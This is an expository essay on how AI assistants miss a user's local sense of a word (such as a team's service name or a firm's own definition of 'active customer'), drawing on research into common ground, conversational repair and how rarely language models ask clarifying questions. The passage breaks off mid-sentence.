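# Recognising when a user's word does not have its usual meaning

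## The problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

People who give work to an AI assistant often use words in ways particular to them. They may use a project's name, their team's jargon, or their company's own definition of a common business term. The local sense of a word is its meaning for a particular user, team or document, when that differs from what a stranger would take it to mean. The default sense is the meaning the assistant's language model gives the word when nothing in the context points to another, usually the most common sense in its training text. An unnoticed mismatch occurs when the user means the local sense, the assistant answers in the default sense, and neither sees the difference.

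Suppose a software team has built a billing service called Atlas, which is also the name of a well-known cloud database. An engineer on the team tells an assistant that Atlas gets slow at the end of every month and asks what to check first. The assistant suggests looking for queries that run without an index, checking whether the cluster has reached its connection limit, and considering a larger tier for the peak days. This is decent advice about the database, but the slowdown comes from the invoicing run, which handles customers one at a time and has more of them every month. The engineer may notice the word "cluster" and realise that the assistant means the database. But the billing service also keeps its records in a database, so some of the advice seems to apply, and the engineer could work on indexes for an afternoon before anyone doubts it.

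In a second invented case, the mistake is harder to notice. A firm counts as an "active customer" anyone with a signed contract, whether or not they have bought anything lately. A manager gives an assistant the firm's records and asks how many active customers there are. The assistant counts everyone who has made a purchase in the past twelve months, as many other firms would, and answers 1,310. By the firm's definition, the figure is 2,040. The arithmetic behind 1,310 is correct and nothing about the number looks wrong, so the manager copies it into a report to the board.

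Neither user has been careless. Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, describe team-specific vocabulary as a natural consequence of sustained, knowledge-intensive work. People who work together long enough will have words like these and mostly stop noticing that they have them.

### Four kinds of case

Suppose the team had called its billing service Zembrik. The term would be new to the model and have no default sense, so the model would have no ready answer. It might still guess from the spelling or the surrounding sentence, and might guess badly, but it could detect that the meaning is missing, and the obvious response would be to ask what Zembrik is.

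Atlas is an example of a name collision, where a local name is also the name of something well known. The model already has a meaning for the name and a lot of correct information about the well-known thing, but the user is referring to something else.

Users may also give a familiar word a different sense. For example, warehouse staff might call a pallet with no paperwork an "orphan", which is neither the word's ordinary English meaning nor its technical meaning in programming.

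"Active customer" belongs to another group of terms, whose general sense is familiar but whose boundaries differ between speakers. The manager and the assistant roughly agree that an active customer is someone who currently does business with the firm, but they disagree about who counts as one. In the "Common ground" chapter of *Using Language* (1996), the Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark remarks that most common word forms belong to the vocabularies of many communities, with different conventional meanings in each. He gives the example of "fruit", which in everyday speech covers sweet, fleshy, edible produce and among botanists covers the ripened ovary of any seed-bearing plant. If Clark is right, cases like "orphan" and "active customer" are ordinary.

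The unknown term is much easier to catch because a reader notices a problem when a word has no meaning to them, or when its meaning does not fit. Zembrik has no meaning to the reader. The other three terms each have a familiar one, so the reader can notice a problem only if that meaning fits poorly, and how poorly it fits depends on how far apart the senses are. A request to move three orphans to bay six is strange enough on the usual reading to give a model a clue, but a request about a slow Atlas is perfectly normal on the usual reading. With "active customer", even checking the results may not help. Nearly everyone who bought something last year also has a contract, so the manager could check ten names from the assistant's list, agree with every one, and still not discover that the list leaves out 730 customers.

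### How a model arrives at a default sense

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text, and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is poor. The model learns how words are used from this text, without being given a dictionary. If most technical writing that mentions Atlas also mentions queries and clusters, the model comes to predict those words after "Atlas". The word's default sense is just this tendency, which context can strengthen or overturn.

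A simple formula captures the trade-off, though no model carries out the sum explicitly:

P(sense | word, context) ∝ P(sense | word) × P(context | sense, word)

The first factor on the right is how common the sense is for that word. The second is how well the surrounding text fits that sense. Suppose 98 of every 100 technical uses of "Atlas" refer to the database, and the phrase "at the end of every month" is three times as likely in a message about some other system. The engineer's phrase lowers the odds in favour of the database from 98:2 to 98:6, but the database still has a probability of about 94%, so the hint is far too weak to make another system the more likely meaning.

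*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) measured both factors in two English verbs. "May" can express possibility or permission; "must" can express obligation or an inference, as in "Alex must be at school" when his bed is empty. In the corpus studies the paper relies on, possibility accounts for 83% of the uses of "may", and "must" carries its obligation-type sense 84% of the time. For each sense, the researchers averaged the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes for the verb in context, then checked which average a new occurrence was closer to. On isolated sentences from parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles, the small model GPT-2 was right 99% of the time on the more common sense of each verb. On the rarer senses it scored 26% for "may" and 8% for "must". Guessing would give 50%, so the model was consistently biased towards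 the more common reading. Pythia, a larger model with 6.9 billion parameters, had similar results for "may" and "must", scoring 99% and 98% on the common senses and 27% and 19% on the rare ones.

When a preceding sentence made the meaning clear, the pull almost disappeared. GPT-2 scored at least 95% on each of the four senses, and Pythia at least 90%.

The pattern has exceptions. RoBERTa, a model that sees the words on both sides of the verb, was far less biased towards the verb's common meaning. GPT-2, when tested without context on mothers' speech to toddlers, did worse on the possibility sense of "may" than on the permission sense, though that set had only 32 examples of the word. The study covers two verbs and models much smaller than those in current assistants, and it estimates training frequencies from existing corpora, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of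 the effect in current products.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied how context changes the way a model processes an ambiguous word. "Mouse" enters the model as the same token in a sentence about the animal and in one about the computer device. As the model processes each sentence layer by layer, its representations of the two meanings separate, and they differ most in the middle layers. The predictions about what comes next differ most in the final layers. The researchers also transplanted the word's internal state from one sentence into the other, and found that late-layer states determined what the model predicted. They saw this in three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

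In both studies, however, every sense had appeared many times in the models' training data, so the models only had to use context to choose among them. The billing service called Atlas appears only in one company's code and chat logs, so the model probably hasn't learned that sense and has to infer it from the conversation. Models can do this when given a definition, but less reliably for common words than for rare ones. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models adopted a newly supplied meaning in about 71% of responses for frequent words and 79% for rare ones.

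### Ordinary ambiguity and missing information

This also distinguishes a local sense from ordinary ambiguity. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and any dictionary lists both. An assistant that suspects the ambiguity can offer the user both meanings from what it already knows. If it does the same for "Atlas", it might offer the database, a book of maps and the Titan of Greek myth, and the user's meaning will not be among them.

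A request is underspecified when it lacks information needed to carry it out as intended. "Book a table for Friday" gives no time and no number of guests. An assistant can find these gaps by checking the request against what a booking requires. The manager's question about active customers has no such gap, because every word has a meaning and the records contain everything needed to compute an answer.

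The line between a hidden difference in meaning and a visible gap in a request is not perfectly sharp. An experienced analyst knows that firms define "active" differently, so when a request uses the word alone, the analyst notices that it leaves out the test for being active and the period it covers. A gap the analyst can see is much easier to deal with than a hidden difference. But the analyst has to know beforehand that the meaning of "active" varies, because the sentence itself doesn't show it.

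### What people share and how they establish it

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from philosophy and the psychology of conversation. The encyclopedia entry *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines common ground as everything that the members of a group take themselves to know, believe, perceive or assume in common. Two people who believe the same thing must also each take the belief to be mutual. This can be spelled out as an endless series (I know it, I know that you know it, I know that you know that I know it), but no one could check such a series. Clark points out that four levels of it for two people already come to 30 propositions.

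The philosopher David Lewis had a more workable version in 1969, which Clark's 1996 chapter adopts. A proposition p is common ground for a community if there is some basis b such that:

1. every member has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to every member that every member has this information;
3. b indicates to the members that p.

Let p be "Atlas is our billing service" and let b be a year of meetings in which everybody called the service Atlas. All three conditions hold for any two engineers on the team. For an engineer and an assistant that has seen none of those meetings, the first condition fails and therefore so do the other two, but the engineer writes as though all three held.

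People can easily make this mistake because they have no direct access to common ground, only their own beliefs about it. In Clark's example, a father and son examine a shell on a beach. The father thinks they both take it for a snail shell, while the son thinks they both take it for a conch. Neither notices the mismatch until the father asks about the snail shell and the son says, "What snail shell?"

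Common ground is either personal, coming from experiences that particular people have had together, or communal, coming from belonging to the same group, such as dentists or San Franciscans. A convention here is a pairing of word and meaning shared across a community. English speakers call a certain animal "dog", French speakers call it "chien", and each word works because everyone in the community expects everyone else to use it. Clark holds that it makes no sense to speak of a word's conventional meaning without saying in which community. On this view, the local sense of "active customer" is as much a convention as the default one, but it is shared by a smaller community.

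A conceptual pact is narrower, a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to refer to something. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, quote a speaker who had to identify an abstract figure for a partner and tried "the person ice skating that has two arms", with a questioning tone. After a few rounds of the same task, partners can just say "the ice skater" and understand each other. An assistant and a user make a pact when they agree, halfway through a job, that "the big file" means the March invoices.

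Clark thinks chatbots are at a disadvantage because they have no biography to share with anyone, and English-speaking ones belong only to the community of English speakers. A physicist will therefore wonder whether a chatbot can follow talk of leptons. This seems too strong as a claim about vocabulary, since models have learned from a great deal of physics. It is much more convincing about the words of a single team, which no public text contains.

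Grounding is the work people do in conversation to establish that they have understood each other. In Clark and Brennan's account, a speaker presents an utterance, which becomes a contribution to the conversation only when the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Repair is the steps speakers take to deal with problems of hearing or understanding. People try to meet the grounding criterion, which is that both sides believe the partner has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is therefore stricter when more is at stake. The figure of 1,310 might be good enough if the manager only wanted a rough idea of the firm's size, but it will not be good enough for the board.

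Nods, "uh-huh" and continued attention are all evidence of understanding. In Clark and Brennan's account, an appropriate next turn is excellent evidence too. A person's answer to a question shows how they understood it. They illustrate this with a Marx Brothers exchange in which a woman asks Chico where she can get a hold of him and he replies that he is very ticklish. His reply shows that he has misunderstood, and she rephrases the question.

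An unnoticed mismatch gets past this safeguard. A fluent answer to the wrong question has the form of an appropriate next turn, so the user takes it as a sign of understanding. Whether the user notices the mismatch depends on how much the answer reveals about how the word was interpreted. Advice about clusters and indexes reveals a good deal, but the figure 1,310 reveals nothing. Clark and Brennan also sort partners by how far they believe they have got: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing, hearing correctly, or understanding. In a mismatch of this kind, the partner wrongly believes she has understood, so she has no reason to ask.

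Defining every term would be safer, but people don't because it is a lot of work. According to the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark developed with Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, people in conversation try to minimise the total work that both do, from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. Under an older principle, speakers should produce a perfect utterance with the least effort. The collaborative version predicts more closely what people really do, which is to say "Atlas", see whether the other person looks lost, and explain only if so. This is efficient as long as listeners who don't understand look lost.

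The easiest way of grounding also depends on the medium. People who are typing can't see each other look puzzled, and handing over the turn takes more effort than it does face to face, so they try to do more within each turn. Clark and Brennan were writing about people at keyboards in 1991, but the same pressure plausibly applies to an assistant, which tends to give its whole answer before the user can object to any of it.

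### Four steps to getting it right

An assistant that handles a local sense correctly has to do four things, and it can fail at any of them.

It must recognise that the word may not have its usual meaning here. In the Atlas case, the only clue was the mention of month end. In the other case, the clue might be a column of contract dates beside the purchase records.

The model must find the candidate meanings. A model trained on a wide range of text could list most of the plausible meanings of "active customer" unaided, such as a customer who bought something in the last 90 days, one who bought something in the last year, or one with a current contract. For "Atlas", the right meaning has to come from the team's documents, an earlier message or the user.

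The assistant must then settle on one reading. It can infer the likeliest one from context, or ask a clarifying question to settle what the user meant before or during the work. It can also go ahead with a stated assumption, telling the user explicitly which reading it has adopted so that they can object. In the example, "1,310, counting anyone who bought something in the past twelve months" would have been enough for the manager to catch the error.

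Finally, the assistant must keep using the user's meaning. It may accept in its second reply that Atlas is the billing service, but be recommending a larger cluster again by its twentieth. This return to the default sense, after the model has been given a local one, is called a reversion. It is a separate failure from not noticing that a word has a local meaning, since an assistant that remembers every definition it is given may still not realise when it needs to ask for one.

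## How people miss and catch differences in meaning

People also use words in different senses when they talk to each other, and they usually understand each other well enough. How they do this provides a standard for judging an assistant and shows which mismatches even two attentive people would miss.

### How far meanings differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common noun's meaning exist in a population. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Abraham Lincoln. Participants saw all 36 pairings of the other nine animals or politicians on the list and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair appeared twice so that the researchers could distinguish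 stable differences between people from careless answers. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about 50% of the time.

The researchers estimated the number of meanings from these answers by grouping people who answered alike. Their statistical model doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, but includes another group only if it explains the answers sufficiently better. To allow for noise, the model assumes that two people with the same meaning will still differ on 12% of pairs, as one person does when asked twice. With up to 100 people per word, this method gave 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

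A sample this small will miss rare meanings, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. In its simplest form, for a reasonably large sample, it is

total ≈ groups found + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one member and f₂ the number with exactly two. Many one-person groups suggest that many more remain unseen. If the sorting gave ten groups, four of them with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 10 + 16/4 = 14. The researchers used a refined version and got totals between about 5 and 50, depending on the word. They summarise this as at least ten to thirty variants even for common nouns.

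A second experiment had similar results. A thousand new participants answered yes-or-no questions about 105 adjectives, such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found 6 to 11 groups per animal. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

The experiments measured what people associate with a word, which can differ even when they use the word for the same thing. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful will presumably still point to the same animal at the zoo. The answers also depend on what a person takes "graceful" to mean, or on whether they compare penguins with other animals by ancestry or by how they swim. So the variation looks more like the case of "active customer", where people agree on the core of a term and differ around it, than like the case of Atlas.

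For every pair in the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The guesses stayed at around two-thirds almost regardless of how many people actually agreed, and rose only where actual agreement was above about 80%. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared mostly believed they were in the majority. If this carries over to words used at work, a user who means something unusual by a term will have very little sense that it is unusual.

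### Egocentric interpretation

Listeners interpret egocentrically when their own perspective leads them to consider something the speaker could not have meant. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, studied this by placing a rack of 16 slots between two people. One of them, the director, told the other how to rearrange the objects. The director, who secretly worked for the experimenters, could not see into some of the slots. In one arrangement, the listener saw three candles, but the director could see only the two larger ones. The director asked for "the small candle". This had to mean the smaller of the two candles both could see, but the smallest candle the listener could see was the one hidden from the director.

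The listeners knew which slots the director could not see, and had played the director's part in a practice round. They still reached for the hidden object in 23% of these trials, and went on to move it in 17%. They never reached for it when it was something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. They took longer to settle on the right object when a hidden one also fit the director's words, by 0.7 seconds at the median. In a second experiment, the 40 listeners put the hidden objects into the slots themselves and still reached for them 20% of the time. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes interpret words from their own point of view and then use what they know about the speaker to correct the result.

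Other psychologists think this underrates listeners. The hidden candle was the smallest of the three, so it may have attracted listeners partly because it fitted the phrase better than the right candle did. *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* (Anderson and Dillon, 2023) reviews later experiments that corrected for flaws in the early designs and found that speakers and listeners generally do consider each other's perspective. Even five- and six-year-olds have been sensitive, from the first stages of understanding a sentence, to what the speaker can see. Tanenhaus, in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, grants that the evidence for egocentrism is striking and says the idea is attractive because keeping track of what is shared might seem to need too much computation and memory to be useful mid-sentence.

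The view that Anderson and Dillon describe as the more recent one is that people use both perspectives at once and weigh them. It can be written as

P(object) = w × P(object | what I see) + (1 − w) × P(object | what we both see)

A listener with w = 0 would ignore the hidden candle, and one with w = 1 would ignore the director. If the hidden candle is the obvious choice from the listener's side, and listeners choose in proportion to these probabilities, a w of about a quarter would produce errors at the rate Keysar and colleagues saw. The dispute is therefore largely one of degree. Anderson and Dillon tested the idea on the verb "come", whose meaning depends on whose location the speaker has in mind. Their results for listeners supported it, but their results for speakers supported only one of its two main predictions.

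People can also take different conversation partners' views into account separately. Listeners did this in *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations* (Zheng and Sun, 2025), which used a Mandarin version of the shelf task with two speakers, one of whom could see more of what the listener saw.

Both sides of this dispute, though, describe people in a better position than the engineer in the Atlas case. In the shelf experiments, the listener knows exactly what the partner cannot see. An engineer typing to an assistant cannot tell which words the assistant lacks, so they could be willing to take its perspective and still get it wrong.

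Speakers have a related problem because a meaning seems obvious once they know it. The essay *Illusion of Transparency* describes an experiment by Keysar and Bly on the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high". They told one group that it meant the future looks good and another that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group expected listeners who had been told neither meaning to arrive at the one it had learned. Similarly, a new member of the billing team may, after a few weeks, come to see the local sense of "Atlas" as simply what the word means.

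*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) tested how well speakers judge whether they have been understood. Speakers tried to convey one reading of an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle". They thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, but listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences. The University of Chicago Chronicle reported that the listeners were confident even when they had very little to go on. People who overheard the recordings and knew the intended meaning estimated the success rate at 56%. Knowing the meaning was therefore not enough to cause the overestimate, and being the speaker seems to add to it.

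Listeners can be more overconfident than speakers about whether a phrase was understood. The Language Log post *Illusions of understanding* quotes an experiment in which Chinese speakers said an ambiguous phrase with one of four meanings in mind. Chinese listeners thought they had picked the right meaning 85% of the time. That estimate was 41 percentage points too high, compared with 26 points for the speakers' estimate. American listeners who knew no Chinese also overestimated their understanding.

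All these experiments used material chosen for its ambiguity, so we cannot use their error rates to estimate how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary conversation. The experiments are better evidence that confidence is a poor guide to whether a misunderstanding has occurred.

### What people expect a chatbot to pick up

Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, looked for the same bias towards a chatbot. They showed 327 students, nearly all native speakers of German, recorded scenarios using ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student called Hannah asks how much longer the cafeteria will be open, and the chatbot tells her another half hour. Some participants learned that she arrived and found people still getting lunch, while others learned that she found the doors locked. In both versions she then says to the chatbot, in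 the same neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria". The chatbot received only her words and was not told what she had found.

Across six scenarios like this one, participants said the chatbot took the remark as sarcastic 35.8% of the time when things had gone badly and 1.4% of the time when they had gone well. Participants also predicted which of two replies the chatbot would give next. They chose the one that responded to the sarcasm (for Hannah, an apology for the wrong information) 17.7% of the time after a bad outcome and 3.75% of the time after a good one.

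The effect is large, but not everyone showed the bias. When the remark was sarcastic, about 38% of answers were a plain "no", meaning the chatbot did not catch it, and more than 80% of the predicted replies missed the sarcasm. Participants judged someone else's spoken conversation rather than writing to a model themselves, and sarcasm differs from vocabulary. The experiment also had no human listener for comparison, so it cannot show whether people expect more or less of a chatbot than of a person.

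Even so, the participants who answered "yes" made much the same mistake as the engineer who writes "Atlas" without explanation. They knew something that settled the meaning, and they assumed the chatbot understood that meaning, which required the same knowledge. Experience with chatbots made no detectable difference, and two-thirds of the sample had a lot of it, so practice alone may not prevent the mistake.

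Closeness might make this worse. Zheng and Sun cite research in which people were more egocentric with friends than with strangers, and the more information they shared, the more they overestimated their common ground. It is an open question whether this also happens with an assistant someone has used every day for a year, but if it does, users could easily start leaving explanations out of their requests.

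### How listeners signal trouble

People can speak carelessly because listeners speak up when something is unclear. Conversation researchers use the term other-initiated repair for cases where a listener signals a problem with hearing or understanding and the speaker then fixes it. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of video recordings, or one every 1.4 minutes. The recordings were of relaxed conversation among families and friends in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language.

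Three formats for asking for clarification made up 92% of the cases, and all 12 languages had them. Suppose an engineer tells a new colleague that Atlas was slow again last night. The colleague can say "Huh?", which signals a problem without locating it, and the engineer will probably repeat the whole sentence. "Which Atlas?" shows that the problem is the word "Atlas". "You mean the billing service?" also offers a possible interpretation, so the engineer only has to say yes.

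Listeners tend to ask for clarification as specifically as they can. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that a listener who has trouble uses a "huh?"-type question 39% of the time in good conditions, 78% with background noise, and 76% when busy with something else. If "huh?" doesn't solve the problem, the listener's next question is usually more specific. This takes the listener more effort than repeating "huh?", but saves effort overall. On average, the question and the fix together are only about as long as the sentence that caused the trouble.

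A candidate understanding can also resolve a mismatch when it is wrong. If the colleague is unsure enough to ask "You mean the database?", the engineer will say no, the billing service.

Most requests for clarification have little to do with what a word means. *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, by Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, marked every such request in a 200-turn stretch from each of 59 conversations in the British National Corpus, about 11,800 turns in all. *Answering Clarification Questions*, by Purver, Healey and colleagues, tabulated 406 requests from the same material, or one in every 29 turns, leaving out a small number of corrections. Nearly half checked what the speaker was asking or claiming, as in "You phoned him?", and over a third checked which words the speaker had said. Only 60, or roughly one in every 200 turns, asked what or whom the speaker meant by an expression.

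In one of these, a man called George mentions a piece of spunyarn, which is tarred rope. The listener asks "Spunyarn?", George confirms that he said spunyarn, and the listener then has to ask what it is. Repeating a word with a questioning tone is one of the most common ways to ask for clarification, but the speaker has to guess whether the problem is the sound, the claim or the meaning. An assistant that asked "Atlas?" could be misunderstood in the same way. Spunyarn is also the easy kind of case, like the invented name Zembrik.

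Over 96% of the requests in the corpus concerned something said no more than four sentences earlier. About 39% of all requests got no apparent answer, but this falls to 17% when cases where the asker carried straight on or the recording was unclear are excluded. Questions about meaning apparently went unanswered less often than requests overall, at 20%.

In writing, people readily start repairs but often leave them unfinished. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, sampled 3,750 posts and their comments from 25 Reddit forums. Someone started a repair in the comments on 58% of the posts, but 44.8% of these attempts got no reply. Strangers on a public forum have little obligation to reply, so an assistant's users would probably answer more often. But users can also leave the conversation, and they may easily ignore a clarifying question at the end of a long message.

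### How partners settle on a name

Partners who keep talking about the same things need fewer and fewer words to identify them. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs showed this in 1986 with tangrams, which are silhouettes built from simple geometric pieces. Two students who could not see each other had copies of the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had them in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put the second set into that order by talking alone. They did this six times, with a new order each time. Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. One of the long descriptions was shortened to "the ice skater", a phrase Clark and Brennan quote.

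The director would offer a description, often tentatively, and the matcher would accept it, question it or suggest a better one. By the time the pair had a short name, both had had several chances to object. Researchers have since given language models the same kind of task.

Susan Brennan and Clark then asked, in experiments published in 1996, why people keep the names they have settled on. When a set of pictures contained several shoes, a pair might call one of them "the penny loafer" to tell it from the rest. Once the other shoes were gone, "the shoe" would have been enough, but many speakers went on saying "the penny loafer" to the same partner. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "the shoe". Brennan and Clark took this as evidence for conceptual pacts, because speakers who chose names from the pictures alone would have had no reason to treat the two partners differently.

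People often put more detail into a description than they need, with or without an earlier agreement, so the continued use of "penny loafer" shows little by itself. The change with a new partner is harder to explain this way, and Zheng and Sun report the same pattern in later research. Psychologists still disagree, though, about how closely people tie a name to a particular partner.

Brennan also summarised five experiments with human and computer partners. Word choice varied a great deal between conversations and little within one, and people typing or speaking to a computer often adopted its terms. This helps a system with a limited vocabulary, but it could be harmful when a difference in meaning has gone unnoticed, because people who use the same word can seem to mean the same thing. If the assistant keeps talking about "the Atlas cluster", the engineer may start saying "the cluster" too,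 thinking of the machines that run the billing service. They would then seem to agree more and more while still talking about different systems.

### Wrong readings that fit

The students with the tangrams had two advantages over the manager asking about active customers. The figures had no usual names, so both partners knew from the start that they would have to explain what they meant, whereas "active customer" already has a usual meaning. The students could also tell from the order of the cards at the end of a round whether they had understood each other, but the manager had no correct list to check the answer 1,310 against.

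Other-initiated repair, in which the listener asks for clarification, doesn't help there either. A listener whose mistaken reading fits the sentence sees no reason to ask, and the speaker can correct the mistake later only if the listener's reply reveals it.

So the rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes includes only trouble that somebody noticed and mentioned. If two people left a conversation with different ideas of what they had agreed, and neither realised, the recording would seem ordinary. Experiments can catch such cases because the experimenter knows what the speaker meant. Nobody has that knowledge for everyday talk, so the rate of unnoticed mismatches between people is unknown.

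A new analyst at the manager's firm would probably learn what "active" meant there within a few weeks, from sitting in meetings, seeing the contract list, and hearing someone mention a client who hadn't ordered in two years. An assistant that sees only the request and the records has no such chances to learn it. A human contractor on the first morning wouldn't have had them either, and could easily have answered 1,310 too.

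## The case for checking before acting

A human contractor who answered 1,310 on the first morning could fairly say that nobody had explained the firm's definition. Some researchers who study conversations between people and language models would hold an assistant to a higher standard. They think its basic mistake is to presume common ground that nobody has established. An assistant should help establish that common ground, which includes checking a doubtful term before it works on the request.

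The view builds on Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, in which partners need evidence that they have understood each other. When the engineer writes that Atlas gets slow at the end of every month, neither the engineer nor the assistant has yet given evidence that they mean the same thing by "Atlas". An assistant that begins with advice about indexes is acting without that evidence.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2023) argues that the model should check what a word means before acting. Users understand their task and the model doesn't, but they often describe it incompletely, so the model should at first be responsible for building common ground. Leaving users to explain their words, because they know the meaning, would often fail, since speakers tend to overestimate how well others have understood them.

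These researchers want an assistant to ask where a person would, as a new colleague might ask "You mean the database?" before offering advice. They don't want it to question everything, which they note people would find irritating.

### What models do in a person's place

Shaikh and colleagues counted three kinds of grounding act, a remark that helps to establish understanding. A clarifying question is meant to prevent a misunderstanding of something already said. A follow-up question accepts what was said and asks for more. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding. They distinguished the two kinds of question with a test from earlier work, which puts "OK" in front of the question. A follow-up question still sounds natural, as in "OK, are you happy about the new job?", while a clarifying question sounds odd, as in "OK, what did you mean by that?"

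They took 100 written conversations of each of three kinds: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For every message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and a brief instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human messages and in GPT-3.5's versions.

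On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gap varied a good deal, as these percentages of messages show:

| Conversation | Grounding act | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| | Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% |
| English lessons | Follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% |
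| | Clarifying question | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | Follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| | Acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| | Clarifying question | 0.3% | 0% |

Much of the 77.5% gap has little to do with checking what somebody means. Shaikh and colleagues read a sample of turns in which the person used a grounding act and the model did not. In about 44% of these turns, the model left out an empathetic acknowledgement. In about 17%, it left out a clarifying question, and fewer than half of those questions concerned a specific ambiguity.

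The model's timing was poor as well. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sources on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In the emotional support conversations, two people agreed on when to use a grounding act with an average kappa of about 0.38, so even people differ a lot. GPT-3.5's agreement with people averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarifying questions. When the researchers instructed it to ask where necessary, its follow-ups rose to 42% of messages, 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Its clarifying questions rose only to 1.2%, and their timing agreed with people's slightly less than chance would produce.

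The study also covered GPT-4 and small versions of Mistral and Llama, all now old. Clarifying questions were hardly more common with GPT-4, appearing in 0.35% of its emotional support messages.

Newer models still seldom ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise that a question was ambiguous when told to judge it, but when given only the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models asked most often, at about 5%. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues removed information from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro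 3.6%.

These figures may understate how often users of some products are asked a clarifying question. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask before they answer, and cite documentation for OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's kit for building agents.

### Who does the checking

*Grounding Gaps* had models stand in for people in existing conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied people using models for their own purposes. It analysed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, it used 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person played the assistant.

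They classified each turn by its effect on mutual understanding. A turn can advance the conversation by making the expected next move, acknowledging what was said, or following it up. It can try to reduce uncertainty, either with a clarifying question or with an overresponse, which gives more than the user reasonably asked for. Or it can address a failure that has already happened, as when a user corrects the assistant, rewords the request, or abandons the conversation and starts again.

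Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. Corrections and rewordings together made up about 23% of users' turns, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. The models overresponded in 45% of their turns and the human assistants in 5%.

The people who played the assistant also asked clarifying questions in only 2% of their turns, as often as the models did. But the models' users had far more to correct afterwards. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, which were not the same in the three collections.

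Failures also tended to recur. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns addressed a failure, but after one such turn, the chance that the next would too was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figure rose from 8% to 32%. This is what one would expect if an early misreading carries over into later replies. It doesn't show that one misunderstanding causes the next, because a difficult task could produce both.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to forecast what the user would do next from the user's opening message alone. They scored it by how often it ranked a message that led to a given outcome above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.61, and GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51. An opening message therefore gives only a faint sign of coming trouble.

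Rifts is a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, built from the forecaster's most confident correct predictions. For some requests, the right response includes a clarifying question, for others a follow-up, and for the rest neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of the others. A model that never asked anything would have scored 24%, the share of test requests that needed no question.

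Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when the forecaster decided which requests got an added instruction to ask. This result is somewhat inflated, because the test used only requests whose outcome a similar forecaster had already predicted correctly and confidently.

### When the first question is not enough

A user's reply to a clarifying question may not settle anything. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested whether models then ask again. They divide ambiguity into five dimensions:

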